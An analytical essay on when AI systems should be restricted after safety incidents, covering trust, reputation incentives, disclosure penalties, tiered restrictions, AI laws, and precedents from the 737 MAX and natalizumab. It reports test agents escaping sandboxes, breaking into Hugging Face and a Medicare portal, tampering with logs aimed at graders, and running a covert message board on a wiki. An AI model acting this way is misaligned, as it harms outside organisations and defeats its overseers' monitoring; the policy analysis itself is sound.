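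A regulator who treats lost trust as separate evidence may count the same incident twice. In the earlier invented example, one incident raised the probability of a dangerous disposition from 10 to 53 per cent, because a model with the disposition was ten times as likely to cause an incident. Suppose the public then loses trust over that incident, and a regulator treats the public's reaction as further evidence of equal strength. The regulator's estimate would rise to about 92 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

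A regulator can avoid counting the same incident twice by asking what the distrustful people know. If they know only that the incident happened, their distrust adds no evidence beyond the incident itself. The ignored alert of 27 June is a separate fact and deserves separate weight. The late notice to Australia is also separate, but it is evidence about how OpenAI reports incidents. The evidence about what the agent would do next is its own conduct on 19 June.

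Opinion polls are especially weak evidence. O'Neill recalls someone who said she didn't trust surgeons and then complained that her operation had been postponed. In August, a JWS Research survey found that 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. The survey came before the public knew about the Medicare breach, and it asked about AI in general, so it can't show whether any particular system is dangerous. In the lecture *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), O'Neill allows that consumer rankings can help when the sample is representative and the products are standardised. Chatbot ratings might meet those conditions for everyday quality, but few users will see a rare, dangerous fault.

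### Who may certify the repair

A stronger claim is that a developer that has lost trust can no longer certify its own repairs. The philosophers Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that when a norm requires someone to do something, other people are entitled to trust them to do it unless there is evidence that they won't. By that reasoning, people are entitled to believe a developer's test results until something undermines them, such as an incident the developer handled badly.

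Ten clean test results lowered the probability of the disposition from 53 to about 11 per cent. They lower it only to 24 per cent if there is one chance in five that the developer would have reported clean results whatever the tests showed, because a model with the disposition then has a 29 per cent chance of receiving a clean report (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.11). If an outside tester reports the results, and the chance that it would have reported clean results regardless is one in 50, the probability falls to about 12 per cent.

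Distrust affects this calculation only by reducing the weight given to the developer's evidence, so the incident is not counted twice. Tests by someone more credible would not need to be discounted in this way. A restriction based on distrust should therefore last only until someone credible has checked the repair.

Outside checking takes time and skilled people, and nobody can do it for every small update. Most of the time customers have to accept the developer's word, and a record of bad handling is a sensible way to decide where to stop accepting it. Lost trust therefore matters even if no company should certify its own repairs, given that it profits from a favourable answer. The doubt should be specific. The missed warnings weaken OpenAI's word that a test environment is secure, and the Medicare delay weakens its word that there have been no other incidents. Neither is much reason to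 doubt the company's figures for how well a model writes code.

A harder problem is that outsiders often see only what the developer shows them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its account of the agents' actions, and asked METR and Redwood to study the agents' behaviour. The US congressman Greg Casar objected that "hand-picked investigators" had received six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period leaves out late May, when staff first saw agents getting online. The investigators may have been honest, but OpenAI's choices limited what they could find. A distrusted developer therefore can't regain trust by hiring a trusted checker and then deciding what the checker may see.

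### Restricting a system that is now safe

The strongest claim is that lost trust justifies restricting a system even if it is now safe. The best argument for this appeals to the rights of the people who bear the risk. A patient may refuse a surgeon who once lied to her, even if the next operation would go perfectly, because she is entitled to choose who operates on her. People whose data and public services are exposed to a developer's agents could claim the same right.

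Lost trust is a good reason to let customers leave and to let a government choose its own suppliers. It is a much weaker reason for a ban, because a ban also decides for people who would accept the risk. If public trust settled the matter, an unpopular company would lose even a safe system, and a company could keep a dangerous one in use through charm and advertising. A regulator needs a reason for a ban that it would apply equally to a company everyone liked.

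Defenders of the claim could reply that institutions can't function without public acceptance. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that damage to an organisation's legitimacy can outlast the system that caused it. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government resigned in January 2021, after the authority had stopped using the algorithm. But the Dutch case also weakens the argument that restricting a system repairs trust, because the families needed compensation and someone to accept responsibility, and switching off the algorithm provided neither.

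Lost trust does not justify a restriction by itself even in the Medicare case, the strongest example for that view because Australians had good reason to be angry. The agent ran on an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Restricting the public ChatGPT in Australia would have taken a different system away from people who had done nothing wrong. Punishing OpenAI for the delay might still be right, but the reason would be to discourage future delays, and a penalty on the company would do that more directly than a limit on a safe product.

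### Reputation as an incentive

Baier's customers may still buy from the poisoned shop because the owner wants to keep making money. Klein and Leffler, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), worked out when such a motive is strong enough to keep a seller honest. They considered goods whose quality buyers can judge only after buying. A seller with a good reputation can charge a premium over its costs. It could make a quick gain by supplying worse goods at the same price, but customers would find out and leave, and it would lose all its later premiums. Honesty is more profitable when the present value of those premiums exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

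With a premium of π a year for ever, starting next year, a yearly discount rate of r and a one-time gain of G, the condition is

π / r > G.

Suppose customers pay a developer an extra $100 million a year because they believe it tests its models thoroughly. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, those extra payments are worth $1 billion today. If skipping the tests would save $400 million, the developer should run them. It can reach this decision from self-interest alone, so customers can rely on it without trusting it. O'Neill similarly says that people are more likely to trust those who visibly have "skin in the game".

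Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers learn of the cheating. If the chance of that is only 30 per cent, the developer expects to lose $300 million and gain $400 million, so cheating pays. Cheating also pays if everyone finds out but customers come back after three years, because three years of lost premium are worth about $249 million.

### Why reputation protects less against AI failures

When faults are rare, a developer could skip an important test for years without an incident, and its customers would not be able to tell whether it had been careful or lucky.

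Severity causes a separate problem, because a disaster can do far more harm than the company responsible can lose. Suppose a shortcut creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million. But if the developer's future premium is worth $1 billion, its expected loss from a ruined reputation is only $1 million. Fines and lawsuits could add to that loss, but only up to what the company owns.

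Faults can also remain hidden after they have done damage. Services Australia learned of the break-in at its own portal only because OpenAI searched its records and emailed the agency. The agency also wasn't a customer in the relevant sense, since it had not chosen to take part in an OpenAI test. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers punish a dishonest seller by taking their money elsewhere, but a victim who isn't a customer can't do that.

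Even customers who leave OpenAI over late reporting may end up with a company that has done the same. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, have also reported incidents months after they happened.

Finally, one developer's failure can damage the others. Suppose that each year there is a 15 per cent chance that another developer's disaster will make the public unwilling to pay extra for any developer's care. The premium of $100 million a year is then worth only about $340 million, and the developer in the example would gain by cheating even if discovery were certain. Careful developers therefore have a reason to press careless ones to improve. OpenAI has said it hopes the whole industry will adopt its standards for disclosing incidents. But this pressure works only if rivals know what has gone wrong,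 and each developer decides how much to tell them.

### How restriction can discourage reporting

If only reported incidents lead to restrictions, a developer gains by reporting less. It also gains by searching less, since it can't report an incident it never found.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits this pattern, though it doesn't prove the motive. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in a day after tracing it to its own agents, when the victim had already announced the break-in. In the Medicare case, which nobody outside OpenAI knew about, the company took 29 days to tell even the victim. In a third case, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, which was based partly on unnamed employees' accounts. According to Satter, who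 covered it for Reuters, OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet.

Existing rules did not clearly cover such cases. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents fits neither category well.

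*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced its own disclosure framework on 16 September and published six more incidents. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Any employee can now flag an incident and ask for it to be published, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. An Australian official's email, released in parliament, cites news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. If the 12-business-day period had started on 12 August, when the Medicare incident was already on record, it would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before the email to Services Australia.

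The Medicare incident was not among the six. There was a good reason not to publish it yet, since describing a flaw before its owner has fixed it can help attackers. An official at Services Australia was planning to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. But this justifies delay only in telling the public. The developer should tell the victim as soon as it knows, and disclosure rules should set a separate, shorter deadline for that.

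OpenAI's framework also leaves the incentive largely unchanged, because a developer that can choose what to report will find it easiest to report incidents that do it little harm. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the framework a step in the right direction but noted that the process "remains internal and voluntary", according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

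### Lighter treatment for disclosure, heavier for concealment

Let c be what a developer loses by reporting an incident, d the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway, and K what the developer loses if it does. Reporting is cheaper when

c < d × K.

If unsafe behaviour is treated the same whether it is disclosed or discovered, c equals K, and hiding it is cheaper unless discovery is certain. The table uses invented costs in millions of dollars.

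| Rule | Cost of reporting (c) | Chance of discovery (d) | Cost if discovered (K) | Expected cost of hiding (d × K) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same treatment either way | 50 | 25% | 50 | 12.5 | Hiding |
| Lighter treatment for prompt reports | 10 | 25% | 50 | 12.5 | Reporting |
| Heavier treatment for concealment | 50 | 25% | 240 | 60 | Reporting |
| Both, but discovery is rare | 10 | 2% | 240 | 4.8 | Hiding |

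In this example, lighter treatment hardly reduces a developer's reason to prevent incidents, because a developer that would otherwise have hidden the incident now loses $10 million instead of an expected $12.5 million.

Prompt reporting can earn a developer a smaller fine or a shorter period of extra supervision, but if the reported fault makes a system dangerous, the system needs restricting however honest the developer has been. If that restriction alone costs the developer $30 million, no leniency can make reporting cheaper than that. With a 25 per cent chance of discovery, concealment would then have to cost a developer who is caught more than $120 million to be more expensive on average than reporting. California gave some weight to concealment in 2023, when it suspended the driverless-taxi company Cruise partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information.

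Heavy penalties can also backfire. A developer that has missed its deadline by a week may decide that it has nothing more to lose by never reporting. The penalty should therefore grow with the delay, so that the developer always has a reason to report sooner. A fixed deadline also means that nobody has to prove a motive. Australia would not need to know whether OpenAI spent those 29 days investigating or worrying about bad publicity.

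None of this works if discovery is rare, as the last row of the table shows. Frimpong says that outside enforcement and whistleblower protection would make companies follow proper procedures when they withdraw a system. Both would help here too. The German wiki story came out partly because employees talked, and each employee who can safely talk raises d.

A developer might still avoid the penalty for concealment by not looking for incidents. Rules could address this by requiring developers to keep complete records and search them at set intervals, and by treating a failure to search like a failure to report. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and Kwon said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. A review like that is likely to find more incidents. If each incident brought the same restriction as one that a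 journalist uncovered, other developers would have good reason not to begin reviews of their own.

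## Forms of restriction and who may impose them

A developer that finds a fault in a system can watch it more closely, take away one of its tools, or withdraw it permanently. These steps burden users to very different degrees, so they should not all require the same evidence.

### From closer monitoring to a ban

The table lists restrictions from the mildest to the most severe. It uses short labels for the four premises of the argument for restriction, which are "disposition" (the disposition is lasting), "sameness" (the system is the same), "risk" (the risk is too high) and "assurance" (there is too little assurance).

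| Restriction | Premises it needs | Evidence that should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Added monitoring | Disposition and sameness, as real possibilities | Many uses without the fault, under a monitor that catches planted failures |
| Fewer tools or permissions | Disposition, sameness, and too much risk when the system has that tool | Safe behaviour with the tool in a closed environment, in situations the developer did not train on |
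| Vetted users only | Disposition, sameness, and too much risk with ordinary users but not with vetted ones | A low failure rate among vetted users, and failed attempts by outsiders to break the ordinary safeguards |
| A pause until stated conditions are met | All four, as the best reading of the evidence so far | The stated conditions, checked by someone other than the developer |
| Withdrawal of one version | All four, well supported, with no safeguard that makes the version safe enough | Proof that investigators blamed the wrong cause |
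| A bar on the developer | Risk and assurance for every system the company runs, because of how the company itself behaves | A period of complete records, prompt reports and clean outside audits |

Imposing monitoring requires less evidence than imposing any other restriction, because users lose almost nothing by it. Before ending it, a developer needs about 3,000 monitored uses without the fault to be fairly sure, by the rule of three, that the fault occurs less than once in 1,000 uses. That count is weak evidence unless the monitor also catches failures planted to test it.

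A partial restriction can be more useful than a complete pause. Suppose each use of a system brings $2 of benefit and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unsafe act that does $50,000 of harm. The expected harm is $5, so the system should not run as it is. A monitor that stops half of the unsafe acts cuts the harm to $2.50, which still exceeds the benefit. But suppose one tool, such as open internet access, accounts for 80 per cent of the harm and only 20 per cent of the benefit. Removing that tool cuts the harm to $1 and the benefit to $1.60. Adding the monitor then cuts the harm to $0.50, so each use brings a net gain of $1.10, compared with nothing under a complete pause. If the unsafe act were ten times as likely, the system would do $5 of harm for $1.60 of benefit even with both restrictions, and a pause would be right.

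In a real case nobody knows these figures in the first few days. A developer can undo a mistaken pause but can't take back a stolen password, so a short pause needs only a reasonable suspicion. AISI acted on that basis in July when it stopped every run within about an hour of noticing unusual data. The longer a pause lasts, the more evidence the developer should have for continuing it.

Whoever imposes a pause should also write down at the start what would end it. Otherwise the pause can become a withdrawal that nobody has had to justify, or end as soon as the product becomes commercially urgent. A procedure in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* could help. When the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which those reasons may no longer hold. A developer could list types of incident there, such as any unauthorised action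 against an outside organisation, and so decide what would trigger a pause before an incident happens.

A withdrawal applies to one version, and that version should return to use only if the original finding was wrong. Investigators might discover, for instance, that a faulty test environment caused the behaviour they had attributed to the model. Further training by the developer produces a new version, which needs its own assessment.

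A bar on the developer needs evidence that the company's conduct makes any system it runs too dangerous, not just evidence about one model's disposition. OpenAI ignored the alert of 27 June and notified Australia late, and both lapses are relevant evidence. But a bar would also remove products that had no part in either lapse, and outside supervision of the company's tests would address the same weakness with much less disruption.

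### Why nobody can recall open weights

All of these restrictions depend on somebody still controlling the model. The developer controls a hosted model because every request passes through its computers. It can add a filter within hours or switch the model off.

Once a copy of an open-weight model is on someone else's computer, it runs without any connection to the developer, who cannot monitor, update or disable it. Users can pass copies on, compress them or train them further, and a simple search may not find the altered copies. A developer can revoke the model's licence, but it then has to find each user and take them to court. A hosting site can delete the files, which makes new copies harder to get but does not remove existing ones.

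Article 3 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal, which means preventing further supply, from recall, which means getting a system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer can withdraw open weights but has no way to recall them. A government can still restrict the organisations that use them. It can forbid a bank to run a faulty model, because it knows where the bank is, but it can do little about an anonymous user.

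This raises the standard of evidence needed before release. Suppose a fault does $1 million of harm a month. If the developer of a hosted model finds the fault after two months and withdraws the model, the harm is $2 million. If copies of an open-weight model stay in use for two years, the harm could be $24 million, or less if most users moved to a repaired version. The permanence also has a benefit. When Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack on its own computers, it didn't have to worry that the model's developer might cut off its access partway through.

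### What the law requires after an incident

A law can require a developer to report an incident without giving anyone the power to restrict the system. The table lists reporting duties and powers to restrict separately for the EU and for the three American states with laws on the most advanced models.

| Law | In force | Duty to report | Power to restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duty from 2 August 2025; the Commission's power from 2 August 2026 | Article 55: serious incidents, without undue delay | Article 93: the Commission may request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
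| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Article 73: within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Article 79: national authorities may order correction, withdrawal or recall |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code: within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None; fines of up to $1 million |
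| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Article 44-B of the General Business Law: within 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | None based on an incident; fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits and safety frameworks from 2028 | Section 15: within 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | None based on an incident; fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

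None of these laws automatically bars further use of a system after an incident. Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest. It requires the national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of a report, under the EU's general rules on product safety. Those rules call for a withdrawal or recall if a product poses a serious risk that cannot be removed any other way. The authority therefore has to respond to the incident, but its response depends on the risk that remains, which is close to the third premise.

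For general-purpose models, Article 93 only lets the Commission "request" measures such as withdrawal or recall, but under Article 101 it can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office may hold talks with the provider first, and the Commission can make any promises the provider makes in them binding. Oddly, the Commission may ask for safety measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawal and recall does not mention an evaluation. A request for either only has to be "necessary and appropriate", like every request under the article.

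The power covers the supply of a model on the European market, so it suits public products better than prototypes. The prototype that led the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, was never on any market. Toh argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky private uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

Under the American state laws, states collect information but leave most decisions to the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that California's law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and on government bodies to verify what the companies say.

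The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that could cause "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The ban would have depended on future risk, not on a past incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor signed the bill on the understanding that the state would rewrite it largely along the lines of California's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the current laws in California, New York and Illinois and lists no such prohibition.

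New York's legislators won a faster reporting deadline than California has. According to Route Fifty, a company in New York must report a critical incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days from when one has definitely occurred. The earlier trigger makes it harder for a company to delay a report until it understands everything about the incident.

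From January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate an advanced model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The ban does not depend on the developer's safety record, so a company with a poor record can still comply.

The reporting duties are also narrower than they look. The Illinois act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with a model's weights and the other from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which must involve the prospect of a single event causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic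 risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have qualified under the first three. It might have qualified under the fourth because the agents tried to tamper with logs, but OpenAI could have replied that these attempts were aimed at automatic graders and did not increase the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare break-in, in which an agent read program files and created a small test file, fits the definition even less well. So two of the incidents that did most to raise the question of restriction might never have reached an Illinois regulator. Singer and colleagues say that California, whose law Illinois largely followed, will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

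An incident report need only contain the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short, plain statement about the incident. Officials must review the report and may share it with other authorities, but they could not tell from those three items whether the model has a lasting tendency to behave unsafely. Customers will learn even less, because Illinois exempts the reports from its freedom of information law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2029.

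The state laws restrict deployment indirectly. California requires OpenAI to publish and follow its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk enough. If OpenAI judged a system too dangerous after an incident and sold it anyway, it would break the law. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the $1 million fine is small, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company above the laws' $500 million threshold.

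### How three countries blocked AI services and restored them

Governments have used ordinary laws on data and online content to shut down AI services. In an early case, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. It also cited a leak ten days earlier that had exposed some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy in response.

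In April the Garante required OpenAI to publish a clear notice, choose a proper legal basis, let people object to the use of their data, and ask users their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. The Garante let the service back before OpenAI had finished the work, giving the company until the end of September to add a stronger age check.

These conditions had the advantage that anyone could check them by visiting the site and looking for the notice and the forms. This was possible because the complaint was mostly about OpenAI's handling of data, so nobody had to establish that the model had a dangerous disposition or that training had removed it.

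The blocks on Grok in January 2026 were a more direct response to unsafe behaviour. xAI's chatbot had been turning photographs of real people, including some children, into sexualised images at users' request. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Malaysia's communications regulator had already demanded better safeguards from xAI and X, the social network that carries Grok. It considered their replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse.

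Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days, when its regulator said that X had introduced the required safety measures. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, about three weeks after its block, based on a letter in which X listed the steps it was taking. It made the return conditional, with continued monitoring and the threat of another block.

The case for these blocks was strong. Grok had produced the images repeatedly, for many people, in the public product, so they were not the result of an unusual test, and the same service was still on offer the next day. Indonesia's grounds for lifting its block were weaker, because it relied on a letter from the company, and such an assurance is insufficient under the fourth premise. The threat of a new block gave X a reason to keep its word but did not show that the safeguards worked. Officials could have tested the safeguards with little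 effort by sending Grok a few hundred varied requests for the forbidden images. If Grok had refused 300 out of 300, its failure rate on such requests would probably have been below 1 per cent. Neither government is known to have published a test like this.

The American suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a response to fears that people would misuse the model, not to unsafe behaviour by the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls from 12 to 30 June after learning of a way round the model's safeguards.

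### Developer, regulator or customer

The developer knows the most about its system because it has the logs, the training history and the weights, and it can act within minutes. It also has the clearest interest in a favourable decision. A Libnanews analysis notes that a company can know its model better than anyone and still have an economic reason to release it quickly. Developers sometimes hold a model back despite that interest, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra based on its own tests. But a developer answers mainly to its owners and customers, who may not include the people its agents harm.

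Customers are well placed to restrict a model's tools and permissions for their own use, but poorly placed to decide whether it should be on sale. A hospital knows things the developer doesn't, such as which of its records an agent can reach and how a wrong entry would affect a patient. It can also remove a permission immediately without asking anyone. But it can't see the training history, and its decision binds nobody else. As long as its own work goes well, it also has little reason to care that an agent might attack a stranger's server.

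A regulator has no product to sell and can bind every supplier at once, so users have less incentive to move to a more careless one. Courts can review its decisions, and voters can replace the government that appointed it. Its main weakness is a lack of knowledge. Libnanews lists what an outside examiner would need to settle, including which version it may examine, whether it can repeat the developer's tests and who decides what happens after a serious failure. The Illinois act begins to address the problem of access. From 2028 large developers must pay for a yearly audit by an outside firm, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Developers must show the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. But the audit checks whether the developer has obeyed the act, so a developer could pass it and still have a dangerous model.

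Regulators have interests too. An official may face an inquiry for approving a system that later does harm, but rarely hears from the people who would have benefited from a safe system that was blocked. Political pressure can instead favour approval if a government regards its AI companies as a national asset.

The developer should impose the first pause on a system's use, because it will usually be the first to know about unsafe behaviour and delay may do the most harm at that stage. If outsiders bear the risk, the developer should not be the only judge of when the pause ends. By then a regulator or an independent examiner has time to examine the evidence, and the developer's interest in a quick return is strongest. Only a public authority should be able to bar a whole company, because rivals and angry customers would both have reasons to misuse that power, and the company should have a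 right of appeal.

### Hinton's independent authority

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose research helped to create modern AI, wants a regulator, not developers, to decide whether a model can be released. In a November 2026 interview with the Guardian, quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he proposed a body like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Companies would have to give it "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. He compared the present approach to the handling of thalidomide, a drug that led to lawsuits after it had caused severe birth defects.

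In October 2023, Hinton and 23 other experts asked governments to be ready to license some AI development and to pause it when worrying capabilities appeared, according to VentureBeat's *AI Godfathers Bengio and Hinton*. He now also backs an international plan for compulsory testing, independent evaluation and shared standards. According to Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026), a Hungarian report on the Guardian interview, Finland and 32 other countries support the plan.

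Hinton's rule would make the fourth premise a standing requirement. No developer's assurance would be enough, even if the company had not lost anyone's trust, and after an incident the developer would have to make its case to the authority again. This avoids the awkward task of deciding which companies deserve suspicion.

President Trump rejects international regulation and prefers to let companies regulate themselves, citing competition with China. This argument against delay has some merit if a rival's models do more harm than the ones held back. It is weaker for a system that has already caused an incident. Holding back one faulty model for a few weeks hampers a country much less than slowing its whole industry, and the country gains little from a model that attacks its own companies.

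In October, 400 scientists, including Hinton and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, called for an oversight body and a public register of serious incidents. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with both men, did not sign. He thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering mistakes, not a threat to humanity's existence. He may be right about the incidents, since many of them began with an open connection that someone believed was closed. But safety authorities in other industries deal largely with engineering mistakes, so his objection doesn't remove the case for an authority, though it suggests that the authority should inspect test environments as well as models.

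The EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Act can already deal with the risks of uncontrolled AI systems. The Act gives the Commission stronger powers than any American state law gives state officials. But it doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, and Hinton's proposal centres on such approval.

The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug has a stated use and a fixed composition, while a general-purpose model can do many different tasks and, as Libnanews points out, can receive new tools after release. An authority could limit a model's approval to stated uses and conditions. It would still struggle to get the statistical evidence Hinton wants about rare disasters, because a trial of 3,000 uses is very unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in a million.

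Approval is also slow and expensive. In an earlier podcast, quoted in Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, Hinton estimated that the work behind a drug application costs about $1 billion and called a similar process "the very least we should have for AI". That would be affordable for the largest developers but not for many of their smaller competitors. Developers also update models every few weeks, so if every update needed approval, repairs would wait in the same queue as new products, and a faulty version might stay in use longer. The authority would need a quick procedure for changes that only add safeguards or remove permissions.

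The most serious difficulty with requiring approval before release is that it can come too late. It would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during a test and the prototype that did most of the damage was never up for release. Hinton regards the break-in as a warning, and Portfolio reports that he compared it to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The scientists' letter handles timing better. It asks that the most advanced models start out cut off from outside networks and under independent supervision, so the outside check would begin while the developer is still testing.

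## What followed serious failures of an aircraft, a medicine and a driverless taxi

The FDA and regulators in other industries also decide whether a product that has hurt or killed people may return to use. The Boeing 737 MAX returned to service after Boeing changed it. The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab returned to the market unchanged, with strict limits on who could take it. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, corrected its cars' software within weeks of a serious crash, but eight months after the crash it still had no permit to carry passengers in California.

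### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. The 737 MAX was a new version of an older model, with larger engines that sat higher and further forward. In rare conditions, such as the approach to a stall, these engines made the pilot's controls feel lighter than regulations allow. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that moved an adjustable surface on the tail to push the nose down.

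MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the aircraft met the air. According to the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), a false reading from that sensor switched MCAS on. Each time the pilots used a switch to correct the tail and then released it, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. After several repetitions, the pilots could no longer raise the nose with the control column alone. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but a warning that they disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

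Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying but ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, when satellite data and wreckage from Ethiopia suggested that the two crashes were linked. In the invented example used earlier, a second, separate incident would raise the probability of a dangerous disposition from 53 to about 92 per cent. The FAA likewise had much better evidence in March than in November, but only because another 157 people had died. Its interim measure had depended on pilots recognising the fault and reacting correctly, and flight data showed that neither crew could manage the effects of the failed sensor.

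Before the aircraft could return to service, the FAA required changes to its design, maintenance and crew training. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors and ignore a reading that differed from the other by more than 5.5 degrees. The new software acts only once per event and stops while the pilots still have enough control to recover. Boeing made the warning for sensor disagreement standard. Airlines had to test the sensors on every aircraft because investigators found that a repairer had miscalibrated the one on the Lion Air jet. Pilots had to complete special training and learn eight new or revised procedures.

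The review also found problems that investigators had not linked to the crashes. One was a very unlikely computer failure that would have required quick action from the pilots, and another was wiring that ran too close together to meet the rules. Boeing corrected both. The FAA also adopted the principle that safety after a foreseeable failure of this part of the aircraft must not depend on how fast the crew carries out a procedure. Its response to the first crash had lacked this principle.

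The FAA had approved the original design in 2017, so its judgement was in question too. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that in October 2019 an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the agency had left too many decisions to Boeing without proper oversight. Insurance Journal (2019) adds that the panel found that the project had too few FAA specialists and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. It also found evidence that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who held FAA authority to approve design changes. The panel still thought that a manufacturer could safely do much of this work if the regulator stayed sufficiently involved.

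For the redesign, the FAA made every compliance decision itself. More than 40 of its staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review. Only about 50 of those hours went on the agency's own flight and simulator tests, while Boeing supplied more than 4,000 hours of test results for it to analyse. Even while trying to be independent, the FAA relied mostly on Boeing's data, though it decided for itself what the data proved. In the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), experts who had taken no part in the original approval found the new design safe, provided that Boeing and the FAA completed a list of further tasks. Pilots and officials from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried out the changes, and Boeing gave foreign regulators the same data so that they could reach their own conclusions.

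The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) shows that the agency also kept responsibility for inspecting each new 737 MAX in person and certifying it. Its approval covered the aircraft's design but not airlines' maintenance, their compliance with the rules or the effectiveness of pilot training, any of which might also have contributed to the crashes.

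### Natalizumab

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats relapsing forms of multiple sclerosis, in which symptoms return in attacks. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Three patients in its clinical trials then developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare viral brain infection that usually kills or severely disables, and two of them died. In February 2005 the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, withdrew the drug and the FDA halted the trials.

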